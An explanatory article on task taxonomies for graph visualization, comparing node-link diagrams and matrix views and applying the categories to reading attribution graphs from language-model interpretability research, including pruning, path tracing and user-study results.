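# Task taxonomies for graph visualization and the questions readers ask of attribution graphs

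## Graphs, their drawings and attribution graphs

In mathematics and computer science, a graph is a set of objects and the connections between pairs of them. The objects are called nodes or vertices, and the connections are called edges or links (Holten, Isenberg and colleagues, 2011). Graphs can describe friendships, roads, phone calls and much else, and the field of graph drawing studies how to turn them into pictures that people can use. Since 2025, researchers who study the insides of language models have had a new kind of graph to read, the attribution graph, which traces how a model got from one piece of text to one output. Readers of an attribution graph ask which nodes feed which, and by what route.

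The emails sent within an office can be represented as a graph in which each employee is a node and an edge joins two employees who have written to each other. If it matters who wrote to whom, the edges need a direction. An edge from Ann to Ben then stands for Ann's messages to Ben, and any replies from Ben are a separate edge from Ben to Ann. If the number of messages matters, each edge also carries that number as its weight. A path is a chain of edges that leads from node to node without going against their direction. If Ann wrote to Ben and Ben wrote to Carol, a path of two edges leads from Ann to Carol, even if Ann never wrote to Carol. A graph is acyclic if no path leads back to its starting point.

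### Two ways to draw the same graph

A node-link diagram shows a graph with a mark for each node and a line for each edge, usually with an arrowhead for direction and a thicker or darker line for a larger weight. Whoever draws it chooses where to put the marks, so the same graph can look like a tidy tree or a tangle. The most common problem is crowding. Lines cross each other and pass behind nodes they don't connect, and arrowheads overlap at the nodes with the most edges.

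A matrix view is a table with a row and a column for every node. A filled cell marks an edge between the row's node and the column's node, and a number or shade in the cell gives the edge's weight. In a directed graph, each edge here runs from the column's node to the row's node. Edges can't cross because the matrix has no lines, but paths are harder to follow. After finding a filled cell in Ann's column and Ben's row, the reader must go to Ben's column to look for the next edge.

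### What an attribution graph contains

A language model takes in text as tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation) and computes a score, the logit, for each token that might come next. Most of this computation happens in two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's, and multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, process it within each position using many neurons. Neurons make poor graph nodes because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, so a drawing full of them explains little.

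In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic worked around this by replacing the MLPs with a second network that is easier to interpret, called a cross-layer transcoder. They trained it to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from features. Features are units that often respond to a pattern a person can recognise, and only a few are active at any moment. Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The original model with features in place of its MLPs is called the replacement model. Running on its own, it roughly approximates the original. For a small 18-layer research model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

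For any single prompt, though, they can close the gap. They run the original model, note by how much the features miss each MLP's output, and add the missing amount back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, meaning how strongly each position draws on each earlier one, and the scaling factors that keep the model's internal numbers in range. What results is a local replacement model, which gives exactly the original's output on that prompt and has no such guarantee on any other. An attribution graph describes the computation in this local replacement model. It has four types of node:

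- token embeddings, the vectors with which the model represents the tokens of the prompt;
- features, with a separate node for each position at which a feature is active;
- reconstruction errors, the missing amounts that the researchers added back;
- outputs, one for each candidate next token whose logit the graph explains.

An edge carries the direct effect of one node on another. For a feature *s* and a later feature *t*, Ameisen and colleagues define its weight as

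A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of *s* on this prompt and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection in the local replacement model. Suppose *s* has an activation of 3 and the connection a strength of 0.5; then *s* adds 1.5 to the input of *t*. If a second feature contributes −0.5 and nothing else feeds *t*, the total input of *t* is 1.0. The addition works this simply because the researchers have frozen everything that would otherwise bend it, and *t* becomes active if its total passes a threshold. "Direct" here means that no other feature lies between the two nodes. The effect may still travel through attention layers on its way from one position to another.

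Tokens and errors have no incoming edges, and outputs have no outgoing ones. Since information in the model flows only from earlier layers to later ones, the graph is acyclic, and every path traced backwards from an output ends at a token or an error.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) includes such a graph. After an example sentence about biologists and the words "Someone who handles financial records is", the open 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model continued with "an". In the graph, features for *accountant* feed features that promote saying "a" or "an", and these feed the output "an". In effect, the model had chosen the noun before the article. Hanna and Ameisen then intervened on such planning features, changing their activity in the model itself, across several sizes of Qwen-3. Where a model had failed on sentences that needed "an", multiplying the features'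 activity by five drastically improved its choice of article. When they held all other features fixed, leaving only direct effects, the boost hurt about as often as it helped. A reader who looked only at the edges from the *accountant* features to the output would therefore miss most of what those features do. A node's total influence on another, which is its effect summed over all paths, differs from the weight of the edge between them.

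Some questions cannot be answered from an attribution graph, however well it is drawn. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the edges show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Error nodes have no interpretation, so a reader cannot trace a path back beyond one. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, in a joint review with researchers from five organisations on the website Neuronpedia, report that errors are sometimes common enough to prevent the tracing of important circuits. They compare a graph to the execution trace of a program, because it can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. The local replacement model may also reach the right output by a different mechanism from the original model's. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another with the effect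 of switching off the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. That is high enough to make the graph a source of hypotheses worth testing, which is how they use it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimate that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

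The shape of the graph also depends on the kind of transcoder. Many groups use per-layer transcoders, which take less compute to train and whose features each write to a single layer. On a prompt that asks for the country belonging to Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found that a per-layer graph had a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, each passing the same information to the next. The cross-layer graph collapsed them all into first-layer features. For one analogy prompt about capitals, the average path from token to output was 2.3 edges long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer one. Shorter paths are easier to follow, but they may leave out steps that the original model really takes, so the number of edges in a path partly reflects the choice of transcoder.

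### Why the graphs need pruning

Software builds the graph automatically. For each feature or output, it makes one backward pass through the model to get the weights of all the edges that end there. This took Hanna and Ameisen from a few seconds to a minute or two per prompt, depending on the size of the model. They kept at most the 7,500 most influential feature nodes so that the graph would fit in memory.

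A full attribution graph is far too big to read. Roughly a hundred features are active at each token position, and nearly any of them can affect nearly any later one. According to Ameisen and colleagues, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, they rank the nodes by total influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of it. They then prune the remaining edges the same way, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

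Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary, but they are still in use. They are the defaults in *circuit-tracer*, an open library on PyPI for making attribution graphs. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) keeps 80% for nodes but uses 95% for edges. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to an image-generating model, with 80% for nodes and 98% for edges. For features in the part of the model that handles the image, this reduced the median number of edges from 272,805 to 16,297 and left a median of 310 nodes. For features in the part that handles the text, the medians were 493 nodes and 61,240 edges.

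How much of an attribution graph a reader sees depends heavily on the pruning threshold. For a prompt asking for the acronym of an invented security group, Ameisen and colleagues pruned the same graph at four node thresholds. It had 236 nodes at 95%, 137 at 90%, 55 at the default 80% and 27 at 70%. Over the same range, their completeness score fell from 0.87 to 0.58. The score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes. So if two nodes in a pruned graph have no edge between them, a reader can conclude only that any edge there was too weak to be kept.

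Even after pruning, attribution graphs are large by the standards of research on human readers. *Exploring the limits of complexity* (Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 152 experiments with people using node-link diagrams. Three quarters used graphs of at most 100 nodes and 200 edges, and the rest tested interactive techniques that showed only a small part of the graph at a time. The 55-node acronym graph has a node count within that range, but a graph with 20,000 edges has at least 100 times as many edges as the graphs in three quarters of the experiments. Anthropic's interface for attribution graphs is also interactive because the graphs are so large. The reader clicks on a node to inspect it, traces a path from there, and picks out a few nodes to build a smaller graph.

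### A graph small enough to check by hand

An invented graph with seven nodes is easier to reason about. Its nodes are three tokens (a, b and c), three features (p, q and r) and one output (y), with error nodes left out. Each edge's weight is its share of the receiving node's input. Ameisen and colleagues use such shares to compute influence. They drop the minus signs and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. This makes nodes comparable but hides whether an edge promotes or suppresses its target. In the invented graph, all edges promote their targets.

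Token a provides the whole input of p. The input of q comes from b (0.8) and c (0.2), and that of r from p (0.6) and q (0.4). The output y receives 0.7 from r, 0.2 from p and 0.1 straight from b. A node-link diagram in the usual style for attribution graphs would have the three tokens along the bottom, p and q above them, r higher up and y at the top, with eight arrows all pointing upwards. As a matrix view, without the empty rows of the tokens and the empty column of y, the graph looks like this:

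| Edge ends at | from a | from b | from c | from p | from q | from r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1.0 | | | | | |
| q | | 0.8 | 0.2 | | | |
| r | | | | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| y | | 0.1 | | 0.2 | | 0.7 |

Which of the two drawings is more readable depends on what the reader wants to find. It may be the direct neighbours of y, everything that c can reach, the nodes that p and q both feed, or a node that most routes to y pass through. Cabouat, Huron and colleagues (2026) argue in *Readability as a multi-measure construct in data visualization* that readability is what a particular reader can do with a picture for a particular goal, not a property of the picture alone. Experiments on graphs support this. In *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*, people did seven tasks with both kinds of drawing. The matrix worked better for most tasks once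 the graphs had more than twenty nodes, but the node-link diagram was better for finding a path at all sizes.

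## The 2006 task taxonomy and its successors

If the better drawing depends on the question, a fair comparison of two drawings needs an agreed list of questions. Lee, Plaisant and colleagues (2006) tried to supply one for graphs in *Task Taxonomy for Graph Visualization*. At the time, researchers had tested only a few graph visualization systems with real users, and the tasks were so specific to one subject that the results were hard to generalize. People still use the list, although it comes from a short workshop paper. Guckes, Eisenhardt and colleagues (2024) used it in *GuidelineExplorer* to sort design advice for graph drawings by task. They chose it over newer lists because those cover special cases, such as graphs that change over time.

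### From food webs to a list of operations

Lee and colleagues first listed tasks from several areas, including food webs, bibliographies and the assignment of students to classes, starting from a list of tasks for tree diagrams from a 2003 contest. They then extracted tasks from published user studies. They compared both lists with ten operations for analysing tables of data, which Amar, Eagan and Stasko had published in 2005 in *Low-Level Components of Analytic Activity in Information Visualization*. The graph tasks all seemed to be combinations of these operations, applied to parts of a graph. When a task didn't fit, they added an operation or a kind of object.

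Amar and colleagues derived the ten operations from 196 questions that students wrote for a visualization class about five data sets (breakfast cereals, mutual funds, cars, films and grocery shoppers). They grouped the questions by what the student wanted to know.

| Operation | What the reader does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve value | reads off an attribute of given items | the mileage of one car |
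| Filter | finds the items that meet a condition | cereals with a lot of fibre |
| Compute derived value | works out a count, sum or average | the average calories of one brand's cereals |
| Find extremum | finds the highest or lowest | the film with the most awards |
| Sort | ranks the items | cars by weight |
| Determine range | finds the span of the values | shortest to longest film |
| Characterize distribution | describes how the values spread | the ages of shoppers |
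| Find anomalies | spots items that break a pattern | cars with unusual acceleration for their horsepower |
| Cluster | finds items with similar values | cereals alike in fat, calories and sugar |
| Correlate | relates two attributes | carbohydrates and fat |

Amar and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of this source. The students had already seen the software they would use, and may have written questions that suited it. Many asked about correlations, perhaps because one program offered scatterplots. Questions from professional analysts, who spend more of their time forming and checking hypotheses, might have produced different operations. This matters here because people who read attribution graphs are much more like those analysts than like students exploring a table of cereals.

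Lee and colleagues added three operations to the ten. *Find adjacent nodes* means finding the direct neighbours of a given node. *Scan* means reviewing a list quickly, without necessarily reading every item. For example, someone looking for Robin Williams can skip every name that doesn't start with R. A *set operation* combines sets of nodes, for instance by keeping only the nodes that two sets share.

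Only the first of the three is specific to graphs, and even that depends on how the data are structured. Amar and colleagues discuss the question of which actors have appeared with Julia Roberts. In a table of films, the reader filters for her films and then retrieves the other actors' names. In a graph where an edge joins any two actors who have shared a film, the reader can answer the same question with one search for adjacent nodes.

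The operations act on seven kinds of object: nodes, edges, paths, whole graphs, connected components, clusters and groups. Whole graphs are included because readers may want to compare several. A connected component is a piece of the graph whose nodes are all linked by paths and have no edges to the rest. A cluster is a set of nodes with many edges among themselves, while a group is any set of nodes that belong together for some other reason, such as a shared attribute or the reader's interest. A node whose removal splits the graph is called an articulation point, and an edge whose removal splits it is called a bridge.

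Lee and colleagues define the shortest path between two nodes as the one with the smallest sum of weights, or with the fewest edges if the edges have no weights. This definition works when weights are distances or costs, but in an attribution graph a larger weight is a larger contribution, so the definition favours weak connections. In the invented graph of the previous section, token a reaches y either through p alone, with weights that add up to 1.2, or through p and r, with weights that add up to 2.3. The first path counts as shorter because its edges are weaker as well as fewer, although y gets far more of its input from r than from p. The answers below ignore weights and count edges.

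### Four kinds of question about connections

The core of the taxonomy is four topology tasks, which concern only what is connected to what. Lee and colleagues illustrate them with a network of friends, a food web and a map of airline routes, and break each example into operations. The same tasks apply to the invented graph, which has eight edges: a feeds p; b feeds q and y; c feeds q; p feeds r and y; q feeds r; and r feeds y.

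An adjacency task is about direct neighbours: which nodes they are, how many there are, or which node has the most. To name Eric's direct friends, the reader finds Eric, finds the adjacent nodes and retrieves their names. To count the kinds of organism that golden eagles eat, the reader must also filter the edges, since an edge in a food web may lead to an animal's predator or its prey. In the invented graph, the direct inputs of y are r, p and b. They appear as the filled cells in y's row of the matrix view and as the starting points of the three arrows that end at y in the node-link diagram. Direction matters here too, since only one of node p's three neighbours, a, feeds it.

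Another adjacency example from Lee and colleagues is finding the most popular person in the network. They assign this a single operation, find extremum, which treats the number of friends as a value stored with each node. A program may well store that number, but a person looking at a drawing has to count the edges, or estimate them by eye, at every node that might have the most.

Accessibility covers everything reachable from a node, directly or indirectly, sometimes within a set number of edges. Lee and colleagues treat it as repeated adjacency. The reader finds a person's friends, then the friends of those friends, and continues until no new names appear. A limit on distance fixes the number of rounds. For example, listing the cities reachable from Seoul with a single change of planes takes two rounds. To find which tokens reach r in the invented graph, the reader works backwards. The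 first round gives p and q, neither of which is a token. The second gives a from p, and b and c from q. These three are the answer, and the search ends there because tokens have no incoming edges.

In a common-connection task, the reader looks for the nodes connected to all of several given nodes, such as everyone who knows both John and Jack. This takes an adjacency search from each man, then a set operation that keeps the names on both lists. In the invented graph, p feeds r and y while q feeds only r, so they share only r.

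The general wording of this task, "connected to all of them", doesn't specify whether an indirect connection counts. The decomposition counts only direct connections. Otherwise y would also be an answer, because q reaches y through r. The difference matters in practice for attribution graphs, where two inputs may have no common neighbour but still meet several steps later. Guckes and colleagues read the task differently, as finding a set of nodes that are connected to each other. On the invented graph, p, r and y would qualify because an edge joins each pair, but that set doesn't answer what p and q share.

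Connectivity, the last of the four, covers shortest paths, clusters, connected components, bridges and articulation points. Lee and colleagues use breadth-first search to find the shortest path from Seoul to Athens. The reader looks at every city one flight away, then every city two flights away, and so on until Athens appears. Because the reader finishes each distance before starting the next, no other path can have fewer flights. In the invented graph, the first round from b reaches q and y, so y is one edge away. The search stops before it follows the longer route to y through q and r. Each of the other connectivity examples breaks down into one step, which is to scan the graph for clusters, components, a bridge or an articulation point.

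### Attributes, browsing and overviews

The taxonomy has three more groups of tasks. Attribute-based tasks use the values attached to nodes and edges. If each edge of a food web records a food's share of an animal's diet, a reader can find the American crow's main food by looking for the edge with the largest value. Finding the strongest input to an output node in an attribution graph is the same task. Even after pruning, a node in an attribution graph can easily have dozens of inputs, so a reader will more often want the strongest few than the full list.

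In a browsing task, a reader may follow a path, for example from grass to a rabbit that eats it, then to a carnivore that eats the rabbit and another that eats that carnivore. The reader may also return to a node to try a different branch, such as a second carnivore that eats the same rabbit. People do something similar in Anthropic's interface when they trace a path by clicking from node to node. In an overview task, a reader makes a quick estimate, such as of a network's size, or looks for patterns and outliers. Lee and colleagues note that a quick estimate is sometimes more important than an accurate answer.

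The 2006 taxonomy also lists some high-level tasks without breaking them down: comparing several food webs, noticing that two nodes stand for the same person, giving a group of nodes a meaningful name, and following how a graph changes over time. Spotting duplicates and naming groups are routine for anyone who gathers features into supernodes.

### Where connectivity comes apart

For a reader, finding a shortest path has little in common with finding a cluster. Judging by the decompositions, the shortest path belongs with accessibility, because both tasks repeat the search for adjacent nodes and differ mainly in when to stop. A reader may see clusters and components at a glance if the layout separates them, as Lee and colleagues point out when they discuss overviews. A bridge may also be obvious if the drawing visibly narrows there. Otherwise, the reader must imagine removing edges one at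 a time, which "scan" describes poorly.

Clustering is also harder to test than finding a shortest path, which has a correct answer that an experimenter can easily compare with a participant's. Lee and colleagues note that clustering, like finding anomalies and correlations, has no such answer.

A result for one connectivity task is therefore weak evidence about another. In the experiment in the previous section, node-link diagrams were better than matrices for finding a path at every graph size, but they may not be better for finding clusters.

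Articulation points also carry over badly to attribution graphs, because the definition ignores both direction and weight. In the invented graph, p and q are articulation points only because removing p disconnects token a and removing q disconnects token c. Removing r disconnects nothing, since p and b still connect y to the rest of the graph. But r provides 0.7 of y's input, so a search for articulation points would miss the node that someone looking for the bottleneck in this computation would want to find.

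### How people look for a path

A decomposition gives one procedure that leads to the right answer. Lee and colleagues say that there may be several ways to break a task down and that they describe only one, so they aren't committed to the idea that people follow it. People mostly don't follow such a procedure when they look for paths.

*Establishing Aesthetics based on Human Graph Reading Behavior* (Huang, 2011) reports eye-tracking studies in which people searching for a path stayed close to the straight line between its two ends, a pattern researchers now call the geodesic-path tendency. Huang, Eades and Hong confirmed it in a controlled experiment. When people's eyes reached a node with several edges, they tended to first try the ones heading towards the target. In a second experiment, people read graphs significantly better when the side branches along the correct path led away from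 the target and so were less tempting to follow.

The most detailed account is by Dawson, Munzner and McGrenere (2015), in *A search-set model of path tracing in graphs*. They showed 12 people 144 node-link diagrams, each with 75 nodes and 150 edges, and asked them to find the shortest path from a red node to a blue one. The participants had up to 90 seconds per graph and used a pen to hover over the nodes they were considering, so that the researchers could see where they searched. They knew the path would have two, three or four edges. They found it in 76.2% of trials when it had two edges, 60.8% when it had three and 32.8% when it had four.

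Dawson and colleagues then reconstructed the paths that people had tried on 24 of the graphs. On average, about two thirds of these paths took the edge pointing most directly toward the target at every step, or at every step except the first or last. People often searched from the blue end as well as the red one. When a path led nowhere, they rarely continued from a promising node in the middle and instead started again from one of the ends, even if that meant retracing their steps. They also followed paths that didn't exist, because an edge passing behind a node looked as if it stopped there.

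None of this resembles breadth-first search, because with an average of four edges per node, a reader who followed every branch would soon have to remember many of the 75 nodes. Heading for the target leaves less to remember, but the first path found may not be the shortest.

The first step in many of the decompositions, finding the node or nodes that the question names, does fit the evidence. Huang describes eye-tracking work by Körner in which people answering simple questions about hierarchical graphs first searched for the two nodes in turn and then reasoned about how they were related. Lee and colleagues suggest leaving the search step out of a user study if the software has a search box.

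It is uncertain how far the success rates apply to attribution graphs. Dawson and colleagues used static pictures of undirected graphs, and a reader who can click on a node to see its connections may do much better. The usual layout, with tokens at the bottom and outputs at the top, may also help because every edge leads upwards, though it could mislead readers when the real route first goes sideways through another token's position. Readers may do worse, however, because a typical pruned attribution graph has far more edges per node than the graphs in this experiment, which had two.

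### Separating why from how

The 2006 list mixes ends and means. Filtering, for example, may be a reader's goal or a step towards another one. Brehmer and Munzner, in *A Multi-Level Typology of Abstract Visualization Tasks* (2013), found this confusion throughout the earlier literature. They proposed describing every task in three parts: why someone does it, how they do it, and what its inputs and outputs are.

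In one of Brehmer and Munzner's examples, a woman wants to show her colleagues the path between two nodes of a large tree. In the 2006 scheme, this is the connectivity task of finding a shortest path. Brehmer and Munzner grant that this description makes her interest clear, but it leaves out that she wants to present the path to others. It also doesn't distinguish between two programs she might use. SpaceTree hides and merges the branches she hasn't selected, whereas TreeJuxtaposer rearranges the tree to keep the parts she cares about visible. In the three-part description, the two programs share the same "why" (present, locate, identify) and "what" (a path between two nodes) but differ in "how".

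The "why" has several levels. At the top, people use a visualization to discover something, to present it, to enjoy it, or to produce something new such as a set of labels. Below that comes the search, which depends on what the person already knows:

| | Knows where it is | Doesn't know where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what to look for | lookup | locate |
| Doesn't know what to look for | browse | explore |

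Having found something, the person identifies one item, compares several or summarizes them all.

The search level distinguishes cases that fall under the same topology task. In the graph from Hanna and Ameisen's work on planning, features for *accountant* feed the features that promote "an". A researcher who already suspects that the model has planned the noun will try to locate *accountant* features among the inputs. A researcher with no such suspicion has to explore the inputs. Both are doing an adjacency task, but a search box helps only the researcher who already has a target in mind.

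Brehmer and Munzner sorted the vocabulary of older schemes into their own. From Lee and colleagues, they placed retrieve value, scan and follow path under "why", and filter, sort, compute derived value and revisit under "how".

Their attention to inputs and outputs also makes it possible to chain tasks. In work with attribution graphs, pruning outputs a smaller graph, and a search for routes takes that graph as input and outputs a list of features to test by intervention. Writing out the chain shows that later steps cannot find an edge that pruning has removed.

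Because the typology is so general, it contains nothing specific to graphs. Brehmer and Munzner leave the "what" for others to fill in and say that their scheme complements specialized ones. They add that it isn't detailed enough for experiments that measure performance, and they acknowledge the limits of assuming that complex reasoning breaks down into small components. A full description of a graph task therefore still needs something like the 2006 categories. Saket, Simonetto and Kobourov (2014) combined the two for tasks about groups of nodes in *Group-Level Graph Visualization Taxonomy*.

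### Tasks that depend on knowing which node is which

Oddo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Visualization Tasks for Unlabeled Graphs*, sorted tasks by how much the reader must know about the nodes. They searched 65 papers for tasks that a reader could do on a graph whose nodes have no lasting, meaningful names, and kept at least one task from 41 of them. They describe each task by its target (what the reader is looking for), its action (what the reader does with the target) and its scope (one of five levels, from a single node or edge up to a collection of graphs). In "Where in the graph are the bridge edges?", the target is a bridge, the action is to locate it, and the scope is the smallest level.

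Labels distinguish graphs that have the same shape, so four nodes can form 38 different connected graphs when labeled but only six when unlabeled. Oddo and colleagues point out that most of the topology tasks in the 2006 taxonomy start from given nodes, so a reader can't begin them without labels. They also object that the taxonomy has no tasks for comparing graphs, although Lee and colleagues mention such comparisons among their high-level tasks.

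The connectivity category includes both kinds of task. Readers have to identify two particular nodes to find the shortest path between them, but they can find clusters, bridges or articulation points from the graph's shape alone. This difference is a better reason to split the category than a general sense that its tasks feel different.

Labels are only the first layer of meaning a graph can have. Oddo and colleagues hold that a graph needs labels before its edges can have lasting directions, and they count weights and signs as attributes, which form a further layer. By these rules, most questions people have about a circuit require labels, and many also require attributes.

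| Question about an attribution graph | 2006 category | What the reader needs besides the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Which nodes feed this output directly? | adjacency | labels, direction |
| Which tokens reach this feature? | accessibility | labels, direction |
| What do these two features both feed? | common connection | labels, direction |
| What is the shortest route from this token to the output? | connectivity | labels, direction |
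| Which input suppresses this feature most? | attribute-based | labels, direction, sign, weight |
| Does the graph have separate clusters? | connectivity | nothing |
| Is there a node whose removal splits the graph? | connectivity | nothing |

Without labels, a reader can learn little from the invented graph. If someone erases the seven letters and the arrowheads, the reader can still count seven nodes and eight edges and see that two of the nodes have only one edge each. But y, p, q and r have three edges each, so the reader can't tell which one is the output. Some measures that sound purely structural also need more than the graph's shape. Computing the average path length from token to output, which Ameisen and colleagues used to compare two kinds of transcoder, requires knowing which nodes are tokens, which are outputs and which way the edges run.

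Questions about shape alone could still help someone with hundreds of attribution graphs and no time to read them, for example to pick out the few that look unlike the rest. Oddo and colleagues, who had such comparisons in mind, estimated how well six kinds of drawing would support 17 tasks without labels. They expected plots designed for comparing whole graphs to do this better than node-link diagrams and matrices. They call these estimates educated guesses and ask others to test them.

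The features in a single circuit have to be labelled, whereas the animals in a food web are already named in the data. Each feature starts with only an identifying number, so somebody has to study what it responds to and describe it, and the description may be wrong. "The inputs of y are r, p and b" is a complete answer to an adjacency task, but the reader can't learn anything about the model from it without knowing what r and p are.

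## Fourteen tasks on one network: node-link diagrams against matrices

An agreed list of tasks lets researchers compare two drawings across the whole range instead of on one or two questions. In *Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations* (2017), Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov tested 557 people online with one network and 14 tasks, most of which they labelled with Lee and colleagues' categories. About two years after that experiment, they repeated it with 307 more people and a second network, and they reported both experiments in *Node-Link or Adjacency Matrices* (2019). Node-link diagrams did better on most questions about single edges and paths, while matrices did better on questions about common neighbours. The 2017 paper is inconsistent about the common-neighbour result, but the later evidence settles it.

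### The network and its two drawings

The nodes are 258 cooking ingredients, and 1,090 undirected edges join the ones that recipes often combine. Okoe and colleagues reduced the network from 381 ingredients by removing weak edges and disconnected pieces so that a web browser could show it smoothly. They had looked at 17 real data sets and chose this one as typical, with about four edges per node, or about eight neighbours for the average ingredient.

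The node-link diagram used *neato*, a common layout program designed to make distances on the screen match distances in the network. The matrix's rows and columns were ordered so that clusters would form visible blocks. Software had found the clusters beforehand, and both drawings showed them in colour.

Participants could zoom, pan and click. Pointing at a node in the diagram turned the node and all its edges green, and pointing at a label in the matrix coloured that row or column. Okoe and colleagues picked these functions after cataloguing what existing programs offer, so the test resembles real use more than one with static pictures would. The functions also reduced the work participants had to do themselves. For example, someone naming a node's neighbours didn't need to pick out its edges from a tangle if they were already green.

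### How the experiment worked

Doing all 14 tasks would have taken too long, so Okoe and colleagues split them into five groups. Each participant did one group of tasks with one of the two drawings (a between-subjects design). Each combination of task group and drawing had between 50 and 65 participants. After training, they did most tasks five or ten times, on different parts of the network, with a countdown that hid the drawing when time ran out. Okoe and colleagues discarded 28 people's answers as probably random because these people had spent about two seconds per task and scored in the bottom tenth.

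They scored the answers in three ways. If the answer was a set of nodes, they used

accuracy = |P ∩ T| / |T|,

where P is the set that the participant selected and T is the correct set. Someone who finds six of a node's eight neighbours scores 0.75. Wrong nodes cost nothing under this formula, so a person who selected the same six and three others would also score 0.75. If the answer was a number, they used

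accuracy = max(0, 1 − |p − t| / t),

where p is the participant's number and t the true one. Answering 3 for a path of four edges scores 0.75. All other answers scored 1 or 0.

The scoring formula for numeric answers can give guesses substantial partial credit. The average shortest path in the ingredients network has 3.3 edges, and someone who answers 3 every time scores at least 0.5 on any path of two to six edges. A middling score on the path task therefore doesn't show that people found paths.

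### The results by task

The table gives the time limits from the first study and the significant differences that Okoe and colleagues report in the journal version, which covers both networks.

| Task | Category | Time limit | Better drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick which of two nodes has more neighbours | adjacency | 15 s | node-link (accuracy and time) |
| 2. Select all neighbours of a node | adjacency, accessibility | 25 s | no clear winner |
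| 3. Pick which of two clusters has more connections inside | overview | 10 s | matrix (accuracy) |
| 4. Select all common neighbours of two nodes | common connection | 30 s | matrix |
| 5. Estimate which of two pairs of nodes is closer | overview | 10 s | node-link (accuracy), matrix (time) |
| 6. Count the clusters | overview | 10 s | matrix (accuracy and time) |
| 7. Estimate which of two groups is larger | attribute-based | 10 s | no clear winner |
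| 8. Decide whether two nodes are in the same cluster | attribute-based | 10 s | matrix (time) |
| 9. Decide whether a highlighted node and a named node are connected | adjacency | 20 s | node-link (accuracy) |
| 10. Give the length of the shortest path between two nodes | connectivity | 60 s | node-link (accuracy), time mixed |
| 11. Remember the answers to task 9 | memory | none | node-link |
| 12. Pick which of three named nodes is connected to two others | common connection | 60 s | matrix |
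| 13. Count the nodes within two edges of a node | accessibility | 60 s | node-link (accuracy) |
| 14. Recognise the nodes highlighted in task 12 | memory | none | no clear winner |

Fourteen tasks and two measures make 28 comparisons, so at the usual 5% level chance alone would produce one or two significant differences. The second network, which shows 2,126 flight connections between 332 US airports (more than six edges per node), is a useful check on this. Okoe and colleagues report that the only significant result that differed between the two networks was the time people took on task 10.

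The matrix unexpectedly did worse than the diagram on Task 9, which was to decide whether two nodes are connected. A matrix should be ideal for this, because the answer is in a single cell, and Okoe and colleagues had expected the two drawings to do equally well. They think the problem was size. A matrix of 258 ingredients has 66,564 cells, only about 3% of them filled, and it would take up as much space if it had no edges. People could hardly read the labels when they zoomed out, and when they zoomed in they had to keep moving between the cells in the middle and the names at the border, whereas in the diagram a node's name is right next to its edges.

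Okoe and colleagues offer this explanation only as a possibility, based on looking at individual trials and trying the tasks themselves. It fits well with one pattern in task 2, where matrix users did worse the further a node's row was from the labels along the top. In their example, accuracy was 0.79 for a node near the top and 0.5 for one at the bottom.

### Common neighbours

The 2017 paper by Okoe and colleagues is inconsistent about task 4. In the results section, they list it among seven tasks on which node-link diagrams were better (1, 2, 4, 5, 9, 10 and 13), but in the discussion section they write that matrices outperformed diagrams on it and suggest why.

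The list of seven is the mistake. The same paper's introduction counts five tasks about connections on which diagram users were more accurate and two on which they were less accurate. The conference slides for the 2017 paper show the diagram winning on tasks 1, 5, 9, 10 and 13, and the matrix winning on task 4. The journal version lists tasks 4 and 12, the two about common neighbours, as the exceptions in which matrices won. Task 2 is also no longer among the diagram's wins, although the journal version's introduction still gives "select all neighbors" as an example of one.

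A matrix suits this task because the reader can compare two lines of cells directly. In the small invented graph from the first section, p's column has filled cells in rows r and y, and q's column has one in row r. The reader scans down both columns together and finds that only row r is filled in both. This takes longer with 258 ingredients, but the reader still doesn't have to remember a list. With a node-link diagram, the reader follows about eight lines from one node, remembers where they end, and then checks about eight more from the other.

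Summaries can easily obscure this result. For instance, Di Giacomo, Didimo and colleagues conclude from the literature in *A User Study on Hybrid Graph Visualizations* (2021) that diagrams usually do better on topology and connectivity tasks if the graph isn't too large or dense, and that matrices do better on tasks about groups. Lee and colleagues' taxonomy classes finding common neighbours as a topology task, so anyone who relied on the broad category would wrongly choose a diagram for it, at least on networks like these two.

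### Long paths, and people who gave up

Comparing two rows also helps explain why matrices fail on longer paths. If two ingredients are one edge apart, a single cell shows it. If they are two edges apart, their rows have a filled cell in common, which the reader can find with one comparison. To discover that they are three edges apart, the reader has to compare the second ingredient's row with the row of every neighbour of the first, about eight comparisons for typical ingredients. For four edges, the reader has to compare the row of every neighbour of one with the row of every neighbour of the other, about 64 comparisons. The average distance in this network is more than three edges.

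Task 13 has a similar problem. To count the nodes within two edges, a matrix user has to read one row, then about eight more, without counting any node twice. A diagram user can see most of these nodes in the same area of the screen, because the layout is designed to place them close together. Someone searching for a path can also use the layout to choose which direction to try first, which isn't possible with a matrix.

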